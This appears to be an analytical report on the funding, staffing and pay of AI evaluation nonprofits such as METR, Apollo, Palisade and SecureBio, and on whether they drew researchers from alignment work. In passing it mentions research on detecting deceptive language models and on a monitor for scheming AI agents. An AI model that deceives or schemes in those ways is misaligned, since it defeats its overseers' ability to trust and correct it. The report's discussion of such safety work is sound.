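The four grants to Palisade total about $4.1 million, 86% of it from Open Philanthropy. All were for general support, so Palisade could spend them on research, policy or communication. Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research* gives the amount of the first large grant, and Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2024) gives its date. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2025) covers the 2025 grant.

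In 2024 Palisade had income of $3.2 million and spent $1.5 million. Impala lists Palisade's largest grant that year as $726,000 and reports that no funder supplied half its income. That is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's award of $1.68 million, which would be just over half. Open Philanthropy may have paid the money in instalments or through more than one charity, or Impala's list may be incomplete. Impala also names Founders Pledge, the Good Forever Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust as funders in 2024.

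Palisade ended 2024 with about $2.3 million in net assets, enough for a year and a half at that year's rate of spending. By December 2025 it was asking for donations again, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had agreed to match them up to $1.1 million. Tyre, Palisade's head of strategy, also helps with grantmaking at that fund. Palisade discloses this on its staff page but does not say there whether he takes part in decisions about grants to Palisade.

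Palisade Research said that reaching the full match would let it operate through 2026 and hire two to four research engineers and two or three science communicators. Planning almost as many communication jobs as research jobs suits an organisation that mainly wants the public to understand its findings, but the communicators would be unlikely to come from alignment teams.

### SecureBio and jobs for biologists

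SecureBio's AI tests created work for people with laboratory experience, although testing AI is only part of its work. According to Intellispect's *Securebio Inc*, it had eight employees at the end of 2023, and it took in $4.3 million and spent $2.9 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $548,000 for SecureBio in the second half of 2023, again as general support.

SecureBio's income rose to $7.3 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Securebio Inc*. Its highest-paid employee that year was Jeffrey Kaufman, who earned $145,000 for leading the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pathogens early. SecureBio's totals for income, spending and staff therefore cover much more than AI evaluation. It had eight employees in 2023, so at most eight AI evaluators were on its payroll that year.

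SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions were written and reviewed by virologists, is a good example of the work AI evaluation offers biologists. A software engineer could run the test and score it, but would struggle to tell whether a question was realistic or its official answer was right. If the official answer is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct one. A reviewer therefore needs nearly as much expertise as the question writer.

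SecureBio again needed biologists to take its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so that it could compare models' scores with those of experts. A test like this needs people to write the questions, check them and take the test. Anyone who has already seen the answers can't provide a useful score, so a single test requires more biologists.

Most of this work is not a full-time job, however. A virologist can write or check a set of questions while still working in a laboratory, just as METR's baseliners could do a few tasks while still working as programmers. The number of experts who contribute to a test is therefore a poor guide to how many people SecureBio employs. In 2023 it spent about $360,000 for each of its eight employees, far more than the salary of its best-paid employee a year later, so much of the money must have gone on things other than staff pay. Some of it may have paid outside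 experts, but laboratory costs for its other projects could also explain the spending.

Permanent staff still have to decide what a test should cover, find the experts and interpret the results. These jobs seem to pay less than those at evaluators that hire machine-learning engineers. Besides Kaufman, SecureBio reported paying a research scientist $114,000 in 2024, well below Palisade's minimum offer of $150,000. A biologist might find that salary attractive compared with a university's, but an engineer with an offer from an AI company probably would not.

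### RAND and its part of Canary

RAND, a large nonprofit that has advised governments since the 1940s, was already testing AI systems when the Audacious Project announced its support for Canary in October 2024. METR described RAND's evaluation work as parallel to its own and focused mainly on misuse, in which people use AI to do harm.

When METR announced the award, it did not state RAND's share. If RAND received everything except METR's $17 million, its share was about $21 million, but some of the money may have covered shared costs. RAND's share presumably funded tests of misuse, though METR gave details only of its own plans.

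METR's announcement also doesn't specify how RAND staffed this work. RAND could have recruited evaluators or reassigned its own researchers, with quite different effects on AI safety. A security analyst reassigned from another RAND project may be new to AI safety but wouldn't appear as a new hire, while an engineer recruited from outside might otherwise have joined METR or an alignment team.

A large institute can also get expertise by interviewing specialists, as RAND did in an earlier project that Ladish described. The researchers were working out how AI companies could stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. They planned to recommend protections for several levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable government hackers. According to AXRP, the team already knew a good deal about the subject but still interviewed leading specialists in government, AI companies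 and elsewhere in the private sector. Ladish thought this was about the best anyone could do, because outsiders get so little information about successful attacks by governments.

Those specialists contributed to the study without leaving their jobs. Evaluating models is more continuous work than answering interview questions, because someone has to build the tests and rerun them for each new model. RAND would therefore have needed at least some staff for its part of Canary, but outside experts could have supplied much of the specialist knowledge, as virologists did for SecureBio.

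McAleese's 2025 list includes neither RAND, a general policy institute, nor SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. One commenter thought he missed a lot of people by counting only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Evaluators at RAND and SecureBio fit that description, so his estimate of about 600 technical FTEs leaves out some of the new jobs in evaluation.

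## Staff numbers and funding compared

By 2025 METR was the largest of the four employers that mainly study AI models. SecureBio and RAND are harder to compare because their staff and spending totals cover a lot of other work.

The 2025 staff numbers in the table are McAleese's estimates. A dash marks a missing figure, though the organisation may well have published it elsewhere.

| | Start | Staff at or near the start | Staff in 2025 | Largest known funder to 2025 | Yearly spending |
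|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022, as ARC Evals | 6 or 7 | 31 (estimate) | Audacious Project, about $17 million | About $10.3 million in 2024 |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | 8 | 19 (estimate) | Open Philanthropy, $3.7 million | $2.3–3.8 million in 2024 (estimate) |
| Transluce | October 2024 | — | 15 (estimate) | — | $1.7 million in 2024 |
| Palisade Research | 2023 | 3 | 6, technical only (estimate) | Open Philanthropy, $3.5 million | $1.5 million in 2024 |
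| SecureBio | — | 8 at the end of 2023, all projects | — | — | $2.9 million in 2023, all projects |
| RAND | 1940s; testing AI by 2024 | — | — | Audacious Project, up to about $21 million for Canary | — |

METR's spending includes about $2.1 million that ARC spent on the team before it left. The estimate for Apollo multiplies the 15 people Apollo employed in May 2024 by the organisation's own figure of $150,000 to $250,000 per person. On these numbers, the first four organisations spent about $16–17 million in 2024, roughly three-fifths of it at METR. ARC's theory programme spent $1.88 million that year.

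### McAleese's count of the field

McAleese's dataset of September 2025 allows a comparison with the rest of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations doing technical AI safety work, with 629 FTEs between them. Three had closed by then, at least as technical research groups: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University. Without them the total is 604. (The foot of the table gives 645, but the rows add up to 629.)

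METR and Apollo together have 50 of the 604 FTEs, or about 8%. Adding Transluce and Palisade brings the total to 71, or about 12%. The next table compares some of these entries with McAleese's 2022 estimates.

| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 |
| MIRI | 10 | 0 |
| ARC | 2 | 4 |
| METR | — | 31 |
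| Apollo Research | — | 19 |
| Transluce | — | 15 |
| Palisade Research | — | 6 |

Three older nonprofits, Redwood, MIRI and ARC, shrank from a combined 24 FTEs to 14, mainly because MIRI ended its technical programme and turned to advocacy. By 2025, METR alone was more than twice as large as the three combined. Someone looking for a job at a safety nonprofit would therefore have found evaluation much more prominent than three years earlier.

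But new employers also appeared in alignment research. Besides Transluce, McAleese lists six interpretability organisations that started in 2023 or 2024, with 50 FTEs between them. Goodfire has 29 of these, almost as many as METR. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50 FTEs in evaluation, as many as METR and Apollo combined.

If both of McAleese's counts were exactly right, METR and Apollo would account for about 15% of the field's growth since 2022. Their true share is uncertain because his second count included more organisations, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting.

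### How reliable the 8% is

McAleese seems to have counted nearly everyone at METR and Apollo as technical staff. His figure of 19 for Apollo is much closer to its total staff of 21 in January 2026 than to the 12 who had technical jobs. His figure of 31 for METR is also close to the 30 people in the New York Times profile a few months later. If about 70% of METR's staff were technical, as its 2026 staff page suggests, the two organisations would have had about 33 technical people between them, or 5% or 6% of the field.

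The total has the same problem, however, because it includes 20 people at the training programme MATS and 18 at Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley. Correcting only the figures for METR and Apollo would understate their share.

Readers mostly worried that McAleese had left people out of his count. The commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that he had counted people who work at AI safety organisations, and that many others, especially in universities, do the same research under another name. McAleese agreed that he had used the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number doing safety research. He gave the example of a researcher who spends part of the week testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods, and said he might add an "other" category. The commenter replied that some people work entirely on safety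 without belonging to a safety organisation.

The same commenter thought Chinese groups were notably missing, and suggested that "Responsible AI" programmes at American universities might also qualify, depending on the definition of AI safety. He asked McAleese to publish his criteria for inclusion. McAleese said he had looked for organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. When another reader asked whether he meant only the danger that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, McAleese answered that the list also covers misuse.

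The 604 people counted in technical AI safety include some who work on computer security, jailbreaks and forecasting, so the 8% is not a share of alignment research alone.

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence made the opposite objection to McAleese's separate list of non-technical organisations. The list showed 25 FTEs at his centre, but he thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. McAleese said he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation and might have guessed too high.

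Undercounting is probably the bigger error in the technical list. If the real total were 900, METR and Apollo's 50 people would be 5.6% of it, and at 1,200 they would be about 4%. Either way, they would be a noticeable but small part of the field.

### Why the data cannot show yearly growth

McAleese also plotted the field's size from 2010 to 2025 and estimated that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. But his dataset has only one staff number for each organisation, and the model applies it to every year since the organisation started. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began.

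The results for the evaluators are clearly wrong. The curve puts METR at 31 people in 2023, although ARC's tax return suggests 18 to 24, and it omits the six or seven people from 2022. It puts Apollo at 19 in 2023, although Apollo had at most eight for much of that year. The curve therefore shows 50 people joining METR and Apollo in 2023 and nobody joining afterwards.

The curve can rise only when a new organisation starts, so it also does not show growth at established ones such as Anthropic. McAleese's 2022 model more realistically assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. It predicted 484 FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the number he later found. One reader of the new analysis thought the field's growth was levelling off in 2025, but McAleese pointed out that the year was not over and that his list could not include organisations that had yet to start.

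There does not seem to be a full update for 2026. Newer figures exist for a few employers, such as METR, which has roughly 35 people, but calculating a new share would also require a new total.

### Funders that already paid for alignment research

Open Philanthropy was the main known funder of both Apollo and Palisade. It recommended about $7.2 million for them in four grants between June 2023 and May 2025. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2024) dates the second Apollo grant, of $2.18 million, to May 2024.

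Open Philanthropy also recommended $2.4 million for several alignment research projects at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, and it had given ARC general support. Evaluators and alignment researchers were therefore applying to the same grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) describes a new organisation focusing on interpretability and on detecting deceptive models, so part of the grantmaker's support for this evaluator paid for alignment research.

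Funding is less closely tied to evaluation staff at RAND. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he put some of it towards training in technology policy. RAND's *Canary* names the Audacious Project as the main funder of its joint work with METR, and says RAND's own discretionary research funds support related activities. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy's gift paid for evaluators.

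The Survival and Flourishing Fund considered evaluators and other safety groups together. After its 2025 round it published suggestions for other donors, with a lower and a higher amount for each organisation. These are not grants. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the amounts included:

| | Lower amount | Higher amount |
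|---|---|---|
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| RAND | $110,000 | $360,000 |
| MATS | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| MIRI | $30,000 | $160,000 |

MATS is the better example here of money for alignment research, since MIRI had already turned to advocacy.

Some money also came through the AI industry. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists Apollo, SecureBio and FAR.AI. Apollo's project was a monitor to detect scheming by AI agents. METR refuses money from AI companies, so it might not be able to accept a similar grant.

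### Donors new to the field

Canary was an unusual project for the Audacious donors. The Audacious Project (2024) announced ten projects that year, which shared more than $725 million. The other nine concerned causes such as school meals, methane emissions, refugees' businesses and new uses for old drugs. Canary's $38 million was roughly half the average for a project.

That was still a large sum for AI evaluation. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), METR and RAND wanted any new AI system to be able, by 2027, to undergo rigorous safety tests before release. If METR spread its $17 million evenly from October 2024 to the end of 2027, it would have about $5.2 million a year, half of what it spent in 2024.

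The Audacious Project named members of its donor group but did not say which of them funded Canary, so those who did may have supported AI safety before.

The other supporters METR lists include technology entrepreneurs such as Dylan Field, foundations that mostly support other causes, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which already made grants for AI safety.

By 2026 some of the money for evaluation was going to other organisations. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, including three for evaluation worth $763,000 in total. None went to the six employers, although Founders Pledge had given $1.8 million to ARC's evaluation team. The largest evaluation grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, which Open Philanthropy had paid to do alignment research. It funded tests of whether models manipulate people, as part of work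 for the European AI Office.

### Did the new money add to the total?

The Audacious award would have increased AI safety funding by its full amount if its donors would otherwise have given to unrelated causes and everyone else had given as much to AI safety as before. However, existing donors may have changed their plans.

Suppose Open Philanthropy had planned to give METR $5 million but dropped the plan after the $17 million award. METR would be only $12 million better off. If Open Philanthropy gave the money to an alignment group instead, AI safety as a whole would still gain $17 million, and some of the benefit would go to alignment research. If it spent the money on malaria, AI safety would gain $12 million.

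The reader who responded to Barnes's appeal in 2025 recommended this sort of change to individual donors. In this way, a new donor to evaluation can help alignment research without funding it directly.

The reverse can happen when an existing donor offers to match other people's gifts. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced pledges to match outside donations at a set rate, and Palisade received one for up to $1.1 million. This gives someone choosing between Palisade and an alignment group without a match a reason to prefer Palisade. A successful appeal might bring in new money or only move money from one safety organisation to another.

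Open Philanthropy could have increased its AI safety budget to fund evaluators, so a grant to one does not prove that alignment research lost money. Testing this would require each donor's yearly budget and a record of the applications it would have funded next, which are not in the recipients' accounts. ARC's theory group, at least, does not seem to have been short of money.

### What each employer could afford to pay

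Pay at the nonprofits ranged from $114,000 for a research scientist at SecureBio to advertised salaries of up to about $500,000 at Transluce and METR. Being a nonprofit therefore did not by itself keep salaries low, and the differences must come from the organizations' funding and the kinds of people they wanted to hire.

A nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, which is the clearest legal limit on what it can offer them. Apollo had no shares to offer and did not pay high salaries before it became a company in January 2026. After that, it could in principle offer shares.

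Reserves also limit how long an employer can promise a salary. At the end of 2024, Transluce had enough money for about three years at its low first-year rate of spending, and Palisade had enough for a year and a half. Apollo had enough for about nine months and METR for about eight, but METR also had the Audacious award. This left Apollo in the weakest position to make long-term offers, which is consistent with its complaints at the time about losing candidates.

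Funding rules limited METR more than Apollo, which could pay for new staff by selling its services to frontier developers. METR refused such money, so it depended almost entirely on donors. Yet METR advertised some of the highest pay of the six, and donors committed $71 million to it in 2026, far more than Apollo is known to have raised. METR's rules excluded some wealthy donors, but its independence probably helped attract others.

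## Where the staff came from and whether alignment research lost them

The evaluators' size limits how many people they could have taken from alignment research, but the actual loss depends on what their staff would have done otherwise. No one seems to have surveyed them about this. Their previous jobs are easier to find and show at least which kinds of employer the evaluators hired from.

### Previous jobs of founders and early staff

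The earlier careers of 19 people at four of the six employers are public, mostly through staff pages and MATS's mentor biographies. The table covers ARC Evals at the end of 2022, Apollo's eight starting members, Transluce in 2025 and everyone on Palisade's undated staff page. It counts each person once, and anyone who had been on the staff of an alignment organisation counts under alignment research, even if they had also worked as an ordinary software engineer.

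| Previous work | METR | Apollo | Transluce | Palisade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research outside frontier developers | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Frontier developers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Other software or start-ups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Study for a doctorate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Computer security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
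| Unknown (approximate) | 6 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 29 |

Nobody in the table came from a job in another science, though Bushnaq's doctorate was in physics. Biologists are missing because the tally includes nobody from SecureBio, which had eight employees at the end of 2023. It also includes nobody from RAND, where the number of people testing AI is unclear. At least 37 people are unaccounted for.

Seven of the 19, or 37%, came from alignment research outside the frontier developers. Adding Barnes, Chowdhury and Hobbhahn, who had done safety research at OpenAI or independently, gives ten, just over half. The proportion is probably lower among the rest of the staff, because employers publish biographies mainly for founders and senior people. Counting all ten, the share across all 56 staff could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 37 had worked on alignment, to 84%, if all of them had. The tally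 is therefore informative about the people who started and led these organisations, but it is very weak evidence about the engineers they hired.

Apollo Research's descriptions of its own staff suggest that its later recruits had more varied backgrounds. In 2023, Hobbhahn and colleagues stressed the starting team's backgrounds in alignment research. By January 2026, Apollo said its staff's earlier experience was in model evaluations, AI policy and general machine learning. This is weak evidence, because companies rewrite such descriptions to suit their current business, but Apollo also said in a job advertisement that it intended to hire people with a broad range of experience.

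METR's best-known later hires also came from varied backgrounds. Cunningham came from data science at OpenAI, Cotra from grantmaking, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research. Only Greenblatt had been working for an alignment organisation. He probably moved during 2026, because a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, still introduced him as being at Redwood. His move came well after the evaluators' first period of growth.

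### Where MATS alumni went

Alumni of training programmes are another place to look for displacement. They had usually decided to work on AI safety before they joined, so an alumnus who takes a job at an evaluator is a more likely case of displacement than a web developer who answers an advertisement. MATS is the largest such programme, with 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

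In early to mid-2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. These were the years in which ARC Evals and Apollo began hiring. The survey got 72 responses, a rate of 46%, so there were about 157 alumni in all. The main results were:

| Current work | Share of respondents | People (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Employed or interning in AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
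| Independent alignment research | 29% | 21 |
| Employed or interning in AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |

Control is research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, while capabilities work makes them more powerful. MATS did not report a separate share for evaluation. When a reader asked about people on safety teams at frontier developers, MATS said they had generally chosen "alignment/control". Employees of METR or Apollo may well have done the same, so the 49% probably includes some evaluators.

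More than half the alumni did not answer, and those who had left the field had less reason to respond. The capabilities figure is particularly fragile. MATS first published it as 7%, then removed two people who had not completed the programme in time and two who had answered too late. According to MATS, two of the three eligible alumni who chose that category worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them combining it with alignment, and the third was at a start-up incubator for safety-related companies.

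A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 responses from a wider range of cohorts. MATS warns that respondents were self-selected and that engaged, successful alumni are heavily over-represented. The employer figures also look unreliable. Among respondents from the latest cohort, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier developer, which is possible only if almost all of them were counted in both categories. The accompanying summary puts the share at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, but no cohort in the table is below 83%. None of these figures separates evaluation from alignment research.

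In a 2025 recruiting statement, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year worked on AI safety or security. More than 200 were at employers that included METR, Apollo and RAND, but also Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood and the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS did not say how many worked at each.

The evaluators' size limits the share of MATS alumni who could have worked for them at any one time, a limit that MATS's surveys do not provide. METR and Apollo had about 50 people between them in 2025. Even if all of them had been through MATS, they would have made up only about 11% of its 446 alumni. Some had not, so the true share must be lower.

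*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses a broader dataset of more than 600 alumni of several programmes. It leaves open which programmes supply which employers, so the share of alumni who joined evaluators is also unclear.

The research topics of MATS participants are better documented. MATS reports that 52% of participants' presentations in the winter of 2023–24 featured interpretability. METR and Apollo had both been recruiting for some time by then, so interpretability remained popular even if evaluation was drawing newcomers away from it. However, participants partly followed the interests of the available mentors, so the figure does not show what they would have chosen freely.

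### The case that alignment research lost people

The founders are the most obvious evidence that these nonprofits drew people away from alignment research. Barnes, three of Apollo's founders and both of Transluce's had done alignment research or closely related university work.

Most of these moves took less from alignment research than they appear to. Sharkey and Braun kept working on interpretability, Millidge soon left Apollo, and Steinhardt kept his Berkeley group. Barnes is the clearest example of an alignment researcher who changed subject. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk about her early plans, she argued that it should be somebody's job to look at models and decide whether they were dangerous enough to kill people. She thought most others working on evaluation were building tests that were more automated and tracked how measurements changed as models grew. She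 wanted to study much more intensively whether a particular model was an existential risk. Alignment research lost her time, but she thought the field gained work that almost nobody was doing.

Another reason for concern is that evaluation work and experimental alignment research require overlapping skills. The overlap was probably greatest for the kind of researcher MATS calls an "Iterator", who quickly runs experiments within an established line of research. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on anonymous interviews in 2024, found that safety teams at frontier developers and safety organisations with fewer than ten people both wanted Iterators most.

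Organisations with 10 to 30 people instead most wanted "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects and help a team grow, and ranked Iterators second. METR and Apollo were both about that size in 2024. If they were typical, they needed managers most, while alignment teams needed experimenters most, so they competed less directly than the overlap in skills suggests. But MATS grouped its results by size, and an evaluator may want different people from an interpretability group with the same number of staff. METR and Apollo were also still advertising for plenty of engineers and researchers.

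Overlapping skills show only that someone could have done an alignment job. Alignment research lost that person only if an alignment employer was also willing to hire them. The evidence on this differs greatly between junior and senior people.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organisation with money could not simply hire more juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. Employers therefore looked for people who could set their own direction with little help. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than qualifications, interviews or publications.

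The best argument for taking displacement seriously is that an evaluator that hires an experienced alignment researcher takes someone whom alignment employers badly want and cannot easily replace. MATS cautions that its account summarises impressions and does not measure the shortage. Its role in the field is also to prepare junior researchers for scarce jobs, so it has an interest in the subject. But its conclusion agrees with METR's experience in 2026, when METR had a large increase in funding and still could not quickly fill its vacancies.

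Evaluators also tried to attract newcomers. In *Which evals resources would be good?*, Hobbhahn wrote that he wanted a bigger field of evaluation that was easy and attractive to join, and that he planned to copy how Neel Nanda had brought people into interpretability research. A successful campaign might have drawn people who would otherwise have started their careers in interpretability, reducing the number of future researchers there without anyone changing jobs. It might also have reached programmers whom interpretability never attracted, and Hobbhahn's proposal does not distinguish between the two groups.

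### The case that evaluators brought people in

METR's early advertisements for web developers and Palisade's for research engineers did not require experience in AI safety. A payments engineer or an operating systems programmer could have got those jobs without ever having considered alignment research. But the people most likely to see the advertisements and apply were those who already followed the field. METR also asked candidates for a trial of several weeks, which would have discouraged people with only a passing interest. The advertisements therefore show that evaluators could hire newcomers, but not how many they hired.

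Biologists are a more convincing example of new entrants, because few alignment teams could have used SecureBio's virologists. But most of their work was occasional, like that of the programmers METR paid to attempt tasks, so the evidence for new entrants is stronger when counting participants than when counting full-time jobs.

The argument applies less clearly to economists. Cunningham was a new entrant only if he would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and as a data scientist at OpenAI, he might have moved to one of its safety teams later.

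The largest group of new entrants may be junior people who already wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a job in it. For example, a graduate counts as a new entrant if no alignment group offered her a job and she would have returned to ordinary software work had METR not hired her as a research assistant.

There were plenty of candidates for safety research jobs. As early as 2023, MATS acknowledged the concern that there were not enough jobs and funding for all its alumni. It named Apollo as one of three alumni-founded teams or organisations that were absorbing talent. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought Apollo would not exist without MATS. Of all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help them.

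Ryan Kidd, who has helped to lead MATS since 2022, has said that the programme accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. He said their best option was often a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company. Kidd thought that without a programme like MATS, junior researchers would realistically have to apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor would answer their emails.

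Competition had become much tougher by the summer of 2026. About 2,200 people applied to MATS, roughly 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers. The other 480 or so finalists outnumbered the combined 2025 staff of METR and Apollo by nearly ten to one. Some were applying for policy work, and reaching the final stage does not prove that someone is ready for a research job. Even so, an alignment team that lost a junior candidate to an evaluator in 2026 would rarely have had trouble finding another applicant, though it may have struggled to find one who needed little supervision.

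Independent researchers, who made up 29% of MATS's respondents in 2024, were already doing alignment research, so if Apollo hired one to test models, alignment research lost a researcher. But several respondents described independent work as a poor substitute for a job. One had been applying for safety positions for years and now found short-term grants too stressful to continue. Another called independent research gruelling and lonely. Someone in that position might have left the field within a year. In that case, the evaluator's offer took a few months of work from alignment research and kept a trained person in AI safety.

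### When the alternative was an AI company

METR wrote in 2025 that it had to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies. This does not by itself show that METR drew people away from alignment research, because only some employees at those companies do alignment research.

In a hypothetical case, METR hires four engineers who each had an offer from an AI company. One would have joined an alignment team, one would have tested models for the company's own evaluation team, and two would have worked on ordinary products. Alignment research loses at most one person. The second engineer does similar work outside the company, perhaps with more freedom to publish and less access to the model. The other two are new to AI safety. The proportions are invented, but METR's statement fits this case and one in which all four had turned down alignment jobs equally well.

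Alignment research may have lost more people to the evaluators than the companies' overall staffing would suggest. People who accepted lower pay at an evaluator probably cared about safety, and many of them would have looked for safety work at a company too, as Hubinger feared when he funded Apollo.

The loss to alignment research also depends on whether the company hired someone else instead. Interviewees at some large organisations told MATS that internal headcount limits stopped them from growing even when they could have managed more people. If an alignment team is allowed to employ ten researchers and receives many good applications, it will employ ten whether or not one candidate goes to METR. Alignment research then loses only the difference between what that candidate and the next would have contributed. A team with no fixed limit that hires whenever it finds someone exceptional may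 end up with one researcher fewer.

Companies also distinguish safety research from putting its results into products. According to the same interviews, the product work requires experienced software engineers who can make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill these jobs mostly from their own engineering staff, so an outside engineer who turned down METR would not have been a likely candidate for one.

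Research teams were more open to outsiders, and the interviewees said that expertise in evaluating language models might help someone get hired. Working at an evaluator may therefore delay a career in safety research at a company but not prevent it, and may make one possible for someone the company would not have hired straight from university.

### How large the loss could be

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 604 technical FTEs, including 50 at METR and Apollo combined and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute who work in evaluation. By this count, alignment research lost at most 100 FTEs to evaluation, though the actual number is harder to calculate. The remaining 504 are in other technical work.

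If all 50 people at METR and Apollo would otherwise have done alignment research, and nobody else took the jobs they would have held, alignment research would have had 554 people instead of 504, about 10% more. This is an extreme case because it counts Apollo's chief operating officer and METR's policy staff as lost alignment researchers.

The 504 also includes people who do not do alignment research. The total falls to 430 without MATS, the shared offices and related programmes in Berkeley and London, the forecasting group Epoch, and the organisations McAleese classed under AI security. The next table uses both totals, and its shares are illustrative because there is no reliable estimate of how many of the 50 would have done alignment research.

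| Share who would otherwise have done alignment research (illustrative) | People | Increase on 504 | Increase on 430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| Half | 25 | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| A fifth | 10 | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Half would be a high estimate of the share of staff lost to alignment research. It is close to the proportion of people in the tally who had previously done alignment or other safety research, but that group is mostly founders and leaders, several of whom continued the same research. The estimate also assumes, again, that alignment employers would have left every position unfilled. For ordinary staff, a fifth may be closer, but the public evidence does not rule out a much higher or lower share.

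McAleese probably missed people elsewhere in the field, which would make these percentages too high. One reader noticed that his new dataset had higher numbers for past years than his old one. The reader reasoned that if McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field all along, the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times his current count. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a different way of modelling growth, so the reader's estimate may be too high. If there were twice as many people in other technical work as he counted, the extreme case would fall from 10% to 5%.

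Counting only technical staff at the two evaluators also lowers the result. The two had perhaps 33 such staff between them, which would add 6.5% to the 504. Including Palisade's six people raises the result by about one percentage point. Transluce's staff are already in the total.

### Why seniority matters more than headcount

In these percentages, a research assistant counts the same as a chief scientist. Because supervision is scarce, losing a few senior people could do as much damage as losing many junior ones.

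Suppose ten of the 50 people at METR and Apollo would otherwise have done alignment research. The loss to alignment research is roughly zero if all ten are junior and the alignment teams fill their places with equally good applicants. But if all ten are senior, each would have supervised four people, and those forty have no other way into the field, alignment research loses 50 people, as many as work at METR and Apollo combined.

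The figure of four is invented, and probably high for people who also do their own research. Each MATS cohort has about 120 participants and about 100 mentors, or 1.2 participants per mentor. At that ratio, losing ten senior people would also mean losing twelve junior places. The total of 22 is 4.4% of 504, a little less than in the case where half of the evaluators' staff would have done alignment research. But MATS mentors supervise part-time, so a senior researcher who builds a permanent team could supervise more people.

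The size of the loss from Greenblatt's move depends on whether it is measured against the field or against Redwood. He was one of about 500 people in other technical safety work, or 0.2%. But McAleese estimated that Redwood had ten people, so it lost its chief scientist and a tenth of its staff. His departure could have affected Redwood's plans for years while barely changing a count of the whole field.

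Senior people keep training others after they join an evaluator. Hobbhahn has mentored MATS participants while running Apollo, and many of METR's research assistants became researchers. A junior researcher who learns to design experiments at an evaluator can later use that skill in alignment research. Alignment research loses more when a senior person specializes in an alignment method that the evaluator does not use, because new staff there will not learn it.

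Few senior recruits are documented as having moved from alignment research to evaluation. Barnes had specialised in debate and Greenblatt in experimental alignment research. Most of the other senior recruits with known careers either continued working on interpretability or had worked in security, policy, grantmaking or business. Recruits whose careers are not public may include more alignment researchers, but probably not many senior ones, because people with long publication records are the easiest to trace.

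### Staff who left the evaluators

Some researchers left evaluators to return to alignment research, which reduces any net loss. Most of the documented cases are from Apollo. Sharkey and Bushnaq went to the interpretability company Goodfire. Stefan Heimersheim went to the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, according to its profile *Stefan Heimersheim*. He has a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge, and at Apollo he worked on methods for taking networks apart and on using interpretability to detect when language models deceive people.

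Millidge is the only Apollo founder known to have left for a company building advanced AI. The later jobs of Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the interpretability team's 2025 paper, and of Braun and Balesni are less clear. Apollo also reported losing some people to industry in its first year but did not name them.

| Documented destination after Apollo | People |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 |
| AI company | 1 |
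| Government | 0 |
| Unclear | 3 |

All three people who left Apollo for alignment research had already been doing interpretability there, so they changed alignment employers rather than moving from evaluation into alignment research. There is no similarly well-documented example of someone who tested models at Apollo for several years and then moved to alignment research.

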